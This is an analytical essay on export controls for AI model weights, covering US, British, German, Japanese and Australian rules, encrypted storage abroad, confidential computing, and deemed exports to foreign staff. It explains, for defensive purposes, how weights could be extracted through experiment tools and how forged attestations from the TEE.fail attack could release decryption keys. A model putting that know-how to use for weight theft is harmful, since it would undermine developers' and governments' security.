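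Foreign governments and the industry objected mostly to the rule as a whole, including its worldwide licensing of chips, so the entry for weights might have survived if BIS had issued it separately. The entry was a sensible way to supervise where American developers stored copies of their weights abroad. It was a much weaker way to keep advanced AI from China, which could train its own models or use open ones. BIS never enforced the entry, so there is no record of licences or refusals to test either judgement against.

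### Removal, and the law now

Exporters were to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025. That month, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but the entry stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, it was unclear during that period which parts of the rule were still valid, because some of them had restated earlier BIS guidance.

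On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about Chinese companies' use of rented computing power, formally rescinded most of the 2025 rule. Morrison Foerster lists 4E091 among the removed provisions. The provision on foreign-trained weights and the warning to cloud providers both depended on that entry, so neither now applies to anything.

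The American list now has no entry for the weights of general-purpose models, but closed weights are still subject to the EAR. Items without an entry fall into a residual class called EAR99, and can be exported to most destinations without a licence. Exporters still need a licence for embargoed countries, for recipients on BIS's restricted lists, and for certain prohibited uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction. A specialised model may fall under another entry. Published weights generally remain outside the EAR.

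BIS can also impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without a public rule. Khawam recounts that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. An American developer that has received no such letter can normally send its closed weights to a company in London or Warsaw without applying for a licence.

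## Weights stored and run on servers abroad

Since 2016, BIS has excluded properly encrypted storage abroad from its definition of an export. A developer can therefore keep a copy of its weights encrypted this way on a server in Dublin without an export licence, even if the weights are on the control list or BIS has sent the company a letter about them. Running the model there is harder to fit into the exclusion, because the weights have to be decrypted for the chips to use them.

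### The American exclusion for encrypted files

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets four conditions, and a file has to meet all of them:

- The file is unclassified.
- The owner has encrypted it end to end.
- The encryption complies with a federal standard, FIPS 140-2 or its successors, and the owner manages the keys according to US government guidance. Other methods qualify if they are at least as effective.
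- Nobody intentionally stores the file in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

Commercial weights are rarely classified, and the large cloud companies sell encryption that meets the federal standard. To meet the condition about countries, a developer whose provider automatically copies files between regions should limit the copying to countries the developer chooses. A file that only passes through China on its way across the internet does not count as stored there.

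"End to end" here means that the file must stay encrypted from the sender, or the sender's security boundary, to the intended recipient, or the recipient's security boundary, and that no third party may have the means to decrypt it. A security boundary is roughly a protected internal network, and it must lie within one country. If a laboratory has one network covering its offices in Virginia and Dublin, and its staff move unencrypted weights between them, the exclusion doesn't apply, however well the network keeps outsiders out, because the weights cross a border in readable form. Microsoft (2022), in a white paper for its cloud customers, quotes BIS as applying the same principle to a cloud company's own traffic between machines.

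The sender and the recipient can be the same person, which suits a developer sending a file to its own rented storage. Microsoft argues that the cloud provider can also be the recipient, so that it may hold the key without being a third party. The wording allows this, but it doesn't help much with weights, because a company in Dublin that has both the file and the key can read the model, and the developer would still have to justify giving it the key.

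BIS also provides that the ability to access an encrypted file is neither a release nor an export. A technician in Dublin could copy the whole terabyte of encrypted weights to a portable drive without this counting as a release or export to the technician.

### Handing over the key

BIS controls decryption keys, passwords and network codes as "access information". Anyone who hands these over knowing that this will release the weights to someone without the required licence needs the same authorisation as for transferring the weights themselves. Emailing the key to a partner in Riyadh who already has the encrypted file is therefore legally much like emailing the weights.

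The knowledge condition protects a developer whose key is stolen, but not the thief, because BIS also requires authorisation for any act that releases controlled technology to oneself.

Whether weights are technology or software makes little difference here, because the provision on access information, unlike the deemed-export rule, also covers compiled programs. A developer would need permission to hand over the key in either case.

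In December 2024 BIS added a provision on software licence keys, which let a customer start or continue using a program. Each key has the same classification as its program. If BIS later imposes a licence requirement, for example because the customer has been added to a restricted list, every new key needs a licence too. This could give a government a useful way to control weights abroad, if they count as software. A foreign host that needed a new key every month would lose use of the model at the next renewal without a licence, even if it had received the file lawfully. However, the provision does not mention decryption keys for weights, and a developer could argue that a decryption key is only access information.

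The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) separately govern military items, which could include a model built for a weapon system. Their encryption exclusion, reproduced in eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, is similar to the Commerce Department's but stricter. The recipient must be the original sender, a US person in the United States, or someone with permission to receive the data. Any alternative to the federal encryption standard must be at least comparable to 128-bit AES, a widely used cipher. According to Crowell & Moring's *State Department Publishes Long Awaited Cloud Computing Rule*, the State Department thought Commerce's phrase "equally or more effective" was too vague to guarantee protection.

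The two departments differ most over decryption. According to Open Legal Blog Archive's *Foreign ITAR Cloud Storage Now Permitted* (2020), the State Department's position is that if an unauthorised person decrypts the data, the owner never properly secured it. A storage arrangement that looked lawful for years can therefore lose its legal basis. Microsoft also reads the arms rules as restricting the use of a key to decrypt technical data abroad, apparently whether or not anyone looks at it. The corresponding restriction in the EAR depends on a release, which normally means someone has inspected the technology or received it in an exchange.

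### When an upload becomes a transfer in Britain, Germany and Japan

Other governments control much the same items, but their officials disagree about whether putting a controlled file on a foreign server is an export. Their guidance is about engineering drawings and similar material, but it is still the best indication of how they would treat weights if they added them to their control lists.

In Britain, the Export Control Joint Unit's *Exporting military or dual-use technology* (2021) defines the destination of a transfer as the location of the intended recipient, regardless of where the server is. A company in Leeds can store a controlled file in Singapore without a licence if only people in the United Kingdom open it. It needs a licence if anyone opens the file overseas, even one of its own employees on a business trip. If a foreign subsidiary will have access as soon as the company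 saves the file, the company needs the licence before uploading it.

British officials recommend encryption to keep out strangers and cloud administrators, but a company that sends an encrypted file to a customer abroad needs the same licence as for an unencrypted one. The owner of the technology, not the cloud company, is responsible for complying. The owner needs a licence if the cloud company's overseas staff will intentionally have access to the file or can review it during maintenance. Microsoft quotes an example from the guidance in which overseas staff handle technical problems on a customer's system, but the customer needs no licence because it has protected the file and the staff are not the intended recipients.

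Under the guidance, if someone overseas uploads technology to a British server and it later goes to another country, this is not a licensable transfer from the United Kingdom. The rule could matter to American developers with servers in London. Even if Britain added model weights to its export control list, it would probably still leave the copy of Claude that Amazon runs in London to American law.

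German officials put much more weight on the possibility of access. *Immaterieller Technologietransfer (ITT)*, a leaflet from the German export control office (BAFA), treats technology as exported when a company makes it available electronically to people outside the EU, even if nobody downloads it. This applies only if the company created the access deliberately and can no longer control or prevent later use. BAFA's examples include opening an intranet to a foreign subsidiary and giving an administrator abroad unrestricted access to the whole network. The leaflet also states that encrypting a file does not remove the need for a licence.

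When an outside administrator's job doesn't involve reading a company's files, BAFA normally doesn't treat the administrator's access as an export if the company has effective safeguards and holds so little controlled technology that the administrator is very unlikely to come across it. This would be difficult to argue for a server that hosts a large model, because the weights take up much of the storage and are the reason the server is there.

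Some products reach the performance that would put them on the control list only after someone unlocks them. BAFA may treat the locked version as unlisted, case by case, if the lock is effective and the exporter can record each unlocking. A developer might argue that encrypted weights with a key in Berlin are such a product. BAFA's statement on encryption weighs against this argument, so the developer would be wise to ask BAFA first.

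German industry has complained for years that storing technology abroad counts as an export. BDLI (2020), the aerospace industry association, said that uploading controlled technology to a cloud server outside Germany was already an export, and asked the government to exempt encrypted files until a third party gets access. OVGU's *Nutzung von Cloud-Diensten im Kontext des Außenwirtschaftsrechts* (2025), a leaflet for researchers at the University of Magdeburg, still listed storage on a server outside the EU as an export in itself.

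In February 2026 Germany made storage somewhat easier for the arms industry. *News on export control* (2026), a note by the law firm Luther, describes a new general licence that lets companies keep certain military software and technology on servers in the EU without applying individually, provided that only companies in the same group have access. The licence would be pointless if such storage didn't require one, so German officials evidently still regard some of these uploads as transfers. It doesn't cover dual-use technology or servers outside the EU. *Reform der Exportkontrolle digitaler Technologien* (2026), an entry by the digital industry association Bitkom in the German parliament's lobbying register, calls for a binding legal definition of cloud computing to reduce uncertainty about what needs a licence.

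According to Microsoft, the EU had issued no formal ruling on cloud storage by 2022, but regulators in some member states had indicated that well-encrypted technology is exported only when people outside the country can access it. Microsoft gave Germany as an example of a state with a broader view of what counts as an export.

In Japan, the treatment of rented storage depends on the purpose of the contract. Under *外国為替及び外国貿易法第２５条第１項及び外国為替令第１７条第２項の規定に基づき許可を要する技術を提供する取引又は行為について* (1992), a notice on technology transfers that the trade ministry (METI) last amended in 2024, a company that rents storage purely for its own use is not providing technology. It normally needs no licence, even if the server is abroad. This does not apply if the company signs the contract knowing that the provider can view, obtain or use the controlled files. If the company learns this later and continues anyway, METI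 treats it as providing the technology from the point when it has had enough time to delete the files.

Under the last provision, a Japanese developer that discovers its host has been reading the weights doesn't immediately become an illegal exporter, but it has to act. Deleting the weights may be too late, since the host could have copied them within minutes.

The table shows how these approaches apply to controlled weights that a developer has encrypted and stored abroad for its own use while keeping the key in its home country.

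| Rules | Is storing the file an export? | What would make it one? |
|---|---|---|
| United States (EAR) | No, if it meets the four conditions | Readable weights abroad, or giving the key to someone who needs a licence |
| Britain | No, if only people in the United Kingdom have access | Access by a person overseas |
| Germany | Probably, if the server is outside the EU | On the stricter reading, the upload itself |
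| Japan | Normally no | Knowing that the host can view, obtain or use the weights |

### Loading the weights

Officials wrote these rules for files that are useful only when somebody reads them. An engineer has to open a drawing to use it, so it is sensible to count a drawing on a foreign server as transferred only when that happens. But model weights become useful when a machine loads them, even if nobody reads them.

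Under the EAR, it is unclear whether storing and running model weights on servers abroad counts as an export. Suppose an American developer encrypts a controlled model in Virginia, sends it to servers that it rents in Dublin, and supplies the key when the servers start. The developer could argue that no export has taken place because the file stayed encrypted between its security boundaries in Virginia and Dublin, it was both sender and recipient, and no foreign person inspected the weights.

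BIS could reasonably reply that the exclusion is for technology the owner has secured by encryption, and that the weights in Dublin are no longer secured in that way. They have left the United States and are now readable in another country, which fits the ordinary definition of an export. The licence exception in BIS's rescinded 2025 rule also supports this reading, since American developers would hardly have needed it for their own data centres abroad if encrypting the file in transit had been enough. The argument remains untested, but a developer would be rash to rely on its lawyer's version. It is safer to assume that the exclusion covers the stored file but stops covering the weights when a foreign machine decrypts them.

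If somebody else owns the servers, the owner's staff may be able to read the memory, and the American definition of a "release" suits this case poorly. According to Microsoft, the Commerce Department has confirmed that the mere ability to access data is probably not a release, and neither is a glimpse too brief to reveal the technology. That is reasonable for an administrator who scrolls past a drawing, but one who copies a terabyte of weights obtains the whole model without reading any of it. BIS would do better to rely on the part of the same regulations that covers "otherwise transferring" technology.

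The British approach leads almost to the opposite result. If a developer in London controls its servers in Dubai and nobody there can open the weights, it has no overseas recipient, even while the chips are using a readable copy. In Japan, a lot would depend on the contract. Microsoft reports that a developer ordinarily needs no licence if the host may view files only with the developer's consent. A host that runs the model and sells access to its own customers, as Amazon does, is in a weaker position, because it is obviously using the weights. (Whether those customers receive an export is a separate question.)

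### Sealed memory and keys held at home

Confidential computing is meant to hide the weights from the host even while the model is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design uses it for the sealed area of memory. The processor encrypts data before sending it to main memory, so an administrator who inspects that memory can't read the data. The accelerator blocks outside access to its own memory, and data is encrypted when it travels between the processor and the accelerator.

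Remote attestation is meant to show the developer, before it sends the key, that a distant machine has these protections. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each processor. When the machine starts, the processor computes a short fingerprint of the software it is loading. It then signs the fingerprint together with a random number that the developer's key service has just supplied, so nobody can reuse an old reply. The key service checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with the expected one. If the host has altered the program, for example to write the weights to a disk, the fingerprint changes and the key service does not send the key.

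A developer can keep some control by running the key service in its own country, because a machine that restarts has to request the key again. But refusing the key doesn't stop a copy that is already running, unless the developer has also programmed the software to stop when it can't renew its permission.

The protections appear to slow models only slightly. In 2024 researchers at the company Phala Network ran language models on Nvidia's H100 accelerator with the protections on and off. The slowdown was under 7 per cent for most typical requests and close to zero for the largest model they tried, which had 70 billion parameters. Most of the slowdown came from encrypting data as it moved in and out of the accelerator, and larger models spend a greater share of their time calculating inside it. A trillion-parameter model needs many accelerators that constantly exchange data, so these figures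 may understate how much the protections would slow it.

Physical attacks are a more serious problem. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. For less than $1,000 they built a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. They used these recordings to recover the secret signing keys of Intel and AMD processors. Someone with a signing key can forge the signed statement, and a key service that accepts the forgery will send the weights' decryption key to an unprotected machine. The researchers showed that the attack also defeats the protection on Nvidia's accelerators, because the accelerator depends on the processor next to it.

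Intel and AMD do not promise protection against people who can tamper with the hardware. This limit may be acceptable for a bank that rents servers from a reputable company and mainly worries about hackers. It is a more serious problem for weights stored in a foreign country, where the host controls the building and the machines and has plenty of time to tamper with them. A developer can reduce the risk by accepting attestations only from particular machines it has inspected, and by putting its own guards in the server room. It would need measures like these anyway, because an ordinary attestation does not establish which country the machine is in.

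No export-control regulator appears to have ruled on whether weights in sealed memory still count as encrypted. The American exclusion and the British and Japanese guidance don't mention the technique. A developer could reasonably argue that no third party ever has the means of decryption. BIS could reply that the processor in Dublin works on unencrypted weights. Sealed memory would probably help more in Britain and Japan, where the developer could use it as evidence that nobody at the host can access the weights. An American developer that wants certainty should ask BIS for an advisory opinion before it sends the file, and describe the physical safeguards as well as the encryption.

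### American models in the Emirates

Companies and governments have so far settled much of this in private, as they did in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose earlier links with China had worried American officials. The two companies gave security assurances to the American and Emirati governments in a binding agreement, but did not publish its text.

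Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Reuters the following month that a later phase of the deal could involve exporting model weights. He said nobody could yet keep weights encrypted while the model was running, and that a solution was at least a year away. Microsoft was therefore considering a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of the data centre with its own entry restrictions.

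The US government then approved exports of advanced chips to a Microsoft-run site in the Emirates. Axios reported in December 2024 that the licence required Microsoft to keep out people from countries under a US arms embargo and people working for organisations on BIS's restricted list. These conditions limit who can use or enter the site, which helps protect the weights, but they don't cover how Microsoft stores them. In November 2025 Microsoft said it was using its chips in the country to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as its own.

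Stargate UAE is a larger project, with the work divided differently. Under the plan announced in May 2025, G42 would build a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, and the first 200 megawatts would open in 2026. The announcement included no terms for handling weights. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements that it described only broadly.

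OpenAI offers local inference in the Emirates on only one model, perhaps because it is cautious about storing weights there or because suitable chips are scarce.

The security conditions in BIS's 2025 rule were far more specific than anything the parties have published about these sites. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the weights in Abu Dhabi are protected better than the rule would have required or much worse.

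### What a host government can do

Contracts and security rules bind the companies, but the host country's government can still send police to the data centre with a warrant, seize the machines, or order local staff to cooperate. It can also change the law to give itself these powers.

A host government that openly seized the servers would probably gain very little besides the chips. The weights on the disks are encrypted, the readable copy in memory disappears soon after the power goes off, and the key service is in another country. Secret cooperation is more worrying, because a government could order an engineer to attach a recording device to a running server and tell nobody. Physical attacks like TEE.fail need this kind of access. The developer can make such an order less useful by employing no local staff who can approve a key or change the software, but it can't easily protect an employee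 who lives in the country and has to choose between two governments.

Japanese universities already ask their researchers to consider whether host governments could access their files. Nagoya University's *ストレージサービス利用における安全保障輸出管理の自主管理ガイドライン* (2022), a guideline on storing controlled technology in the cloud, tells users to check that the host state's agencies will not view or take their files. Users who are in doubt should specify the country where the provider keeps the server. If they later find that officials can freely access the files without a legitimate reason, such as a criminal investigation, they should suspend the contract and delete sensitive files.

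The exception for criminal investigations is sensible for research data but risky for weights, because an investigator with a valid warrant could obtain a working copy of the model. Any later leak from the police would be as damaging as one from the company.

Some governments have proposed or signed agreements for "data embassies", which give servers some of the legal protection of a diplomatic mission. Estonia signed the first with Luxembourg in 2017, so that it could restore essential government records if an attack or invasion disabled its systems at home. Luxembourg agreed that its officials would not enter the Estonian server rooms without permission, and that the equipment and data would be immune from search and seizure. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 that would go further, letting foreign governments and companies run data centres there in which a foreign country's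 law applies to the data.

A data embassy would deal with the warrant, but the arrangement would need some adapting for commercial weights. Estonia was protecting its own records, whereas American weights belong to private companies. The US government would have to use diplomacy to protect a company's property, or the host would have to grant immunity by statute, which it could later repeal. Sending the weights to a data embassy would also still be an export under current US law, because a building in Riyadh is outside the United States even if it is immune from Saudi courts.

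The host government would also keep control of everything around the building. It could cut off the electricity without entering, which would stop the service and leave only the encrypted file on the disks. If it forced its way in to reach the running machines, it would openly breach the agreement and damage its relations with Washington and with every other customer it hoped to attract. This is a deterrent for a government that wants to be a centre for foreign data. The deterrent would be much weaker in a war, or if the government valued the weights more than those customers.

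## Foreign nationals with access to weights at home

A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers in California avoids most of the problems of foreign hosting. But many of the people who work on those servers are citizens of other countries, and under American law, showing them controlled technology can be an export even if the technology never leaves the building. Few other governments have a rule this broad.

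### Who counts as a foreign person

The deemed-export rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* covers "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. According to the bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the rule applies to every foreign national except permanent residents (green-card holders), people who have become US citizens, and protected people such as refugees. Engineers on temporary work visas are therefore foreign persons no matter how long they have lived in the country, and so are tourists and diplomats.

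Only the most recent citizenship or permanent residence matters, so an engineer born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. If someone's status is unclear, for example because of a link to a foreign missile programme, the Bureau of Industry and Security considers their family, work and finances to decide which country they have stronger ties to.

A deemed export needs a licence only if sending the same item to the foreign national's country would need one. Since ECCN 4E091 was removed, an American laboratory can normally let foreign engineers access the weights of a general-purpose model without applying for a licence. Even under that entry, an exception covered most permanent employees. BIS could require licences again by relisting weights or by sending the company a letter, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026. That letter affected Anthropic's own foreign staff.

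### What counts as a release

Technology is released when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or when somebody passes it on in speech or writing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) explains the limits of this definition. Inspection can involve hearing or touch as well as sight, but it has to reveal something, and a brief look at a machine doesn't necessarily teach anyone how to build it. "Theoretical or potential access" isn't a release, because nobody has learned anything yet.

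Three commenters worried that the regulation didn't make this explicit enough. BIS thought its intention was clear and left the wording alone. The statements about brief viewing and potential access are therefore in BIS's explanation of the rule, not in the rule itself. They are good evidence of what "release" means, but BIS could revise them more easily than the regulation.

BIS also said that an employee who uses a password to open a controlled file without the required licence can be liable for the release even if she doesn't know the file is controlled.

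The deemed-export rule covers source code, which is the text that programmers write, but not object code, which is the version that a computer runs and is very hard for a person to read. This is probably because a foreign employee can run object code without learning how it works. If the rule covered object code, employers could need licences just to let foreign staff use controlled engineering software.

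Model weights resemble object code, since a machine can run them and people can't make much sense of them. But someone who copies a compiled program doesn't get the source code, which is usually more valuable. Weights have no source code behind them, so a copy contains nearly everything the developer paid for. If weights counted as object code, a foreign employee could take a copy home on a portable drive, and no export would occur until the drive left the country. Since the removal of 4E091, no published entry classifies weights as technology.

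### Three employees

Suppose BIS again requires a licence for one company's weights and again treats them as technology. The company employs three Indian citizens on temporary visas: an infrastructure engineer who can copy the weights, a researcher who can run experiments on them but can't open the file, and a salesperson who only uses the internal chat tool.

As long as the engineer only has permission to copy the file, she has potential access, which BIS said is not a release. If she opens the file and examines the numbers, that is a release on any ordinary reading. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June 2026 order, also says that access to the weights themselves is probably a release.

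The case is harder when an engineer, like the administrator of a foreign server, copies the whole file without looking at it. BIS would again have to rely on the words "otherwise transferring", which it kept in 2016 because it regarded releases as only one kind of transfer. A company that gives her a copy has therefore probably exported it. The sentence that assigns a deemed export to a country mentions only releases, but BIS would presumably use her citizenship anyway.

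The researcher can learn almost nothing about individual weights from a test score, but she may be able to work them out exactly if her experiments return the values computed inside the model. In simplified form, one step of a model multiplies a list of numbers, x, by a table of weights, W, to give an output y = Wx. If she sets the first number in x to 1 and the rest to 0, the output is the first column of W. She can get the whole table by repeating this for each position. For 10,000 positions, that would take 10,000 short runs, which a computer could do quickly.

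A foreign national who can run experiments on a model has only potential access to its weights until she runs one that reveals them. If she does, she has read the weights just as if she had opened the file. An experiment might also reveal only some of the weights or an approximation of them, and neither the regulation nor the 2016 explanation indicates how much is enough to count as reading them. She probably also reads the model's training source code, and the company might need a licence for that even if her experiments reveal no weights.

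The salesperson's case is the easiest. She sends questions and receives answers, so she never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that treating this as a release of the model would be a considerable stretch.

BIS could object that she might use the model's answers to train a copycat model, a technique called distillation. The essay replies that people can also reverse-engineer source code from object code, with difficulty, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. The comparison is reasonable but not conclusive, because BIS excluded object code by name and has never done the same for a model's answers. The stronger argument is that she has not seen the weights.

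An internal chat tool can still cause a deemed export if the company has connected it to its code library. The salesperson could ask for a controlled program and receive the source code. The company would then have released the code, even though the model's weights stayed hidden.

### Other ways to draw the line

The American arms rules, ITAR, are stricter about nationality. Under *22 C.F.R. § 120.50*, a release to a foreign person counts as an export to every country where she holds or has ever held citizenship or is now a permanent resident. A release to the Iranian-born Canadian engineer would therefore count as an export to both Canada and Iran.

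ITAR is also clearer about copying. *Export Controls* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, notes that ITAR's definition of technical data includes software directly related to weapons, with no exclusion for object code. A release includes using a password or key to enable a foreign person to "access, view, or possess" unencrypted data. For a model built into a weapon, giving the infrastructure engineer a readable copy would count as a release, whether or not she looked at it.

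Japan's rule originally depended on residence. A company needed permission to give listed technology to a non-resident, but a foreigner normally became a resident by taking a job at an office in Japan or by staying six months. On 1 May 2022 the trade ministry began treating some residents as non-residents because of their foreign ties:

- people who work for a foreign government or company and have to follow its instructions
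- people who receive a large financial benefit from a foreign government, with a quarter of annual income as the benchmark
- people who act in Japan on a foreign government's instructions

These categories apply to Japanese citizens too. A Japanese professor on a foreign government's payroll may fall under the rule, while a Chinese engineer with a job in Tokyo and no such ties does not. The rule is better targeted than a test based on nationality, but it depends heavily on people disclosing their income and obligations, which the most dangerous people have the strongest reason to hide.

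Australia moved closer to the American approach with its Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024. Since 1 September 2024, a company in Australia has needed a permit to supply listed technology to a foreign person there, unless an exception applies. Criminal penalties have applied since 1 March 2025. The exceptions cover citizens and permanent residents of 25 countries, including Germany and Japan, with separate exceptions for Britain and the United States. There is no such general exception for citizens of India or China. Australia's control list largely follows the multilateral ones, so it wouldn't normally cover a general-purpose AI model.

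The EU has no general equivalent. Under its 2021 dual-use regulation, an electronic export involves sending technology out of the EU or making it available to someone outside. An Indian engineer who opens listed technology in a Paris office normally does neither. A narrower provision covers technical assistance to residents of other countries who are temporarily in the EU, if the assistance may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.

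The table shows what would happen if a local company gave an engineer access to listed technology. She was born in China, is now a Canadian citizen, and works in each place on a temporary visa.

| Rules | Treatment |
|---|---|
| United States, dual-use items (EAR) | An export to Canada |
| United States, arms (ITAR) | An export to both Canada and China |
| Japan | Normally no permission needed, unless she has one of the listed foreign ties |
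| Australia | A supply to a foreign person, but exempt because Canada is on the list |
| European Union | Normally not an export |

### How many licences, and how many researchers

In fiscal year 2001 the US Commerce Department approved only 822 deemed-export applications and rejected 3, according to GAO's *Export Controls*, a summary of an early audit. The approvals made up almost a tenth of all the export licences it approved that year.

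GAO's *Export Controls* (2011) compared licences with work visas. Between fiscal years 2004 and 2009, the United States approved about 1.05 million specialist visas in high-technology fields for people from 13 countries of concern. Over the same period, Commerce licensed the release of technology to 3,178 people from those countries, or about three for every thousand visas.

Many of the other visa holders didn't work with anything that needed a licence, so the gap doesn't measure how many employers broke the rules. GAO recommended that Commerce examine a sample of visas to find out, but later closed the recommendation as not implemented. By then Commerce had improved its outreach and its use of immigration data, but it had never estimated how many licences were missing.

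Penalties were also rare. Over those six years, Commerce fined 14 companies a total of about $2.3 million for unlicensed releases to foreign nationals, an average of about $164,000 each. Violations of the arms rules can cost much more. Boeing agreed to pay $51 million for unauthorised transfers of defence data to foreign persons and related violations, according to the law firm Buchalter (2026).

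AI companies depend unusually heavily on foreign researchers. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among the top fifth of researchers working at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States, up from 27 and 31 per cent in 2019. The 2022 figures suggest that more than three-fifths had probably grown up abroad, though where someone took a first degree is only a rough guide to where they grew up. The share who count as foreign persons is smaller, because many have since become citizens or permanent residents.

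A strict rule for weights could therefore affect a large part of a laboratory's research staff, and licences would take time. BIS took an average of 62 days to process export licences of all kinds in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, according to the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026).

### Technology control plans

A company with a deemed-export licence usually has to show how it will keep the employee away from anything the licence doesn't cover. It does this in a technology control plan, which describes where the company keeps controlled technology, who may use it, and how it keeps everyone else out.

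A useful plan for an AI laboratory would start by listing every place that holds readable weights, including backups and the machines that run experiments. The company would then decide which employees can copy the weights and which can only run approved experiments. It would record each access, check the records for unusually large transfers, and cancel permissions when somebody changes jobs. The researcher's experiment tool would need particular attention, since a tool that returns the output of any chosen step could reveal the weights to her.

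GAO found in 2002 that the Commerce Department rejected very few applications and so relied heavily on the security conditions in its licences, but had no effective way of checking whether companies met them. Commerce set up a monitoring programme in fiscal year 2006 and dropped it after fiscal year 2007, citing its budget and other priorities. GAO later recorded that Commerce had acted on its recommendation.

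BIS already accepts screening instead of a licence when the employer is abroad. Suppose a company in Dublin has permission to hold controlled American technology and employs a Chinese engineer. Under one of several options in the regulations, the company can let the engineer use the technology without a separate licence if it has safeguards against diversion, gets a non-disclosure agreement, and screens the engineer for "substantive contacts" with countries under a US arms embargo. These contacts include regular travel to such a country, a home or business there, and a salary from there. The company must keep the screening records for at least five years and show them to BIS on request.

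The same engineer could need an individual licence at a laboratory in California. If screening is good enough in Dublin, it would seem good enough in San Francisco, where American investigators can visit the company much more easily.

### Is nationality a good test?

The security case begins with insiders, who can take the weights without breaking in. GAO's 2022 report cites a 2006 counterintelligence assessment that a significant amount of protected technology leaves the United States each year after being released to foreign nationals in the country. It also cites American intelligence officials who say Chinese law requires all Chinese entities to share technology with the country's military and security services. A foreign employee may face pressure that most American colleagues don't, especially if her family still lives in her home country.

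Insiders have also stolen AI technology. In March 2024 prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who worked for Google in California, with taking confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. These laws apply to thieves of any nationality, but they work only after the theft. A licence lets the government examine an employee before she gets access, which matters more for weights than for most secrets because nobody can take back a copy.

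The government has been reluctant to use this power in the part of the chip industry closest to AI. When BIS restricted advanced chip technology in October 2022, it exempted deemed exports, so American companies could share that technology with Chinese employees without a licence under the new controls. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024), BIS and other agencies concluded that the benefit of foreign talent outweighed the risk that employees would pass on the technology. Companies later commented that licensing would interfere with recruitment, force out experienced staff and disrupt projects.

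The inspector general didn't dispute that choice but criticised BIS for doing too little about the remaining risk. BIS relied on companies' internal controls but had no programme to assess them. BIS pointed out that companies have a strong commercial reason to protect their secrets. But a company racing to release its next model may still accept weaker security than the government wants. BIS agreed to take further steps, starting with outreach to the companies concerned.

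Critics also object that nationality rules encourage discrimination. GAO's 2022 report describes complaints from members of Congress, Asian-American organisations and researchers that enforcement at universities may involve ethnic profiling. Many concerned the Justice Department's China Initiative, which began in 2018. Critics said most researchers indicted under it faced charges over false statements or undisclosed ties, not theft or espionage. The department dropped the initiative's framework in February 2022.

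Employers can also misapply the rule. In August 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had refused to hire refugees and people with asylum and had wrongly cited export controls as the reason. Neither group counts as foreign persons under those controls. The department dropped the case in February 2025, so no court decided whether the company had broken the law. Clearer guidance would help prevent such mistakes, but it wouldn't help engineers on temporary visas, whom the rule is meant to treat differently.

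The rule is also poorly targeted. It covers a visa holder whose only foreign tie is a passport, but not a green-card holder who takes money from a foreign government. A person can also change which country BIS considers by becoming a permanent resident of another country, even though her relatives and loyalties stay the same.

Even officials have struggled to apply the deemed-export rule. On Commerce's advice, the National Institutes of Health applied for 37 deemed-export licences. Commerce spent 17 months processing the applications before telling the agency that it no longer needed to apply. In an earlier study of universities, GAO did not identify any violations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Warns of Possible University Export Control Violations*. That is weak evidence of safety, since auditors could miss a careful thief, but it is also a poor basis for requiring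 licences for thousands of people.

For model weights, it would probably be better to restrict copying for everyone and to screen for foreign ties among the few people who need to make copies, whatever their citizenship. This would have most of the security benefit of a nationality rule and would also cover an American citizen bribed by a foreign intelligence service. It would drive away fewer researchers, because most could continue their experiments without being able to copy the weights. It wouldn't replace licensing entirely. An employee who passes the screening could come under pressure years later, so the company would need to repeat its checks and keep monitoring the access records.

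## Whether remote use of software counts as an export

Almost everyone abroad who uses an American AI model receives only its answers, like the salesperson with the internal chat tool. Companies had to ask whether this kind of use is an export long before chatbots, because they were already selling access to ordinary software and computers over the internet. BIS replied in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, each a letter in which the agency explains to one company how the rules apply to the facts it has described.

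The three letters support the view that remote use is not an export, but they settle less than people often assume. German officials have interpreted the EU's rules in almost the opposite way.

### 2009: renting out computing power

In October 2008 a company asked BIS about cloud computing and about grid computing, which spreads a job over many loosely connected machines. Customers supplied data, and the company's computers stored it or ran programs on it. The company wanted to know whether the EAR applied to this service, whether it was the exporter of the results, and whether it had to ask customers their nationality.

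The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied that providing computing capacity is a service outside the EAR, because the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology. The provider therefore had no duty to ask about nationality. It would be exporting if it sent customers controlled software to help them connect. The EAR would also apply to any unpublished manuals or technical advice it gave them.

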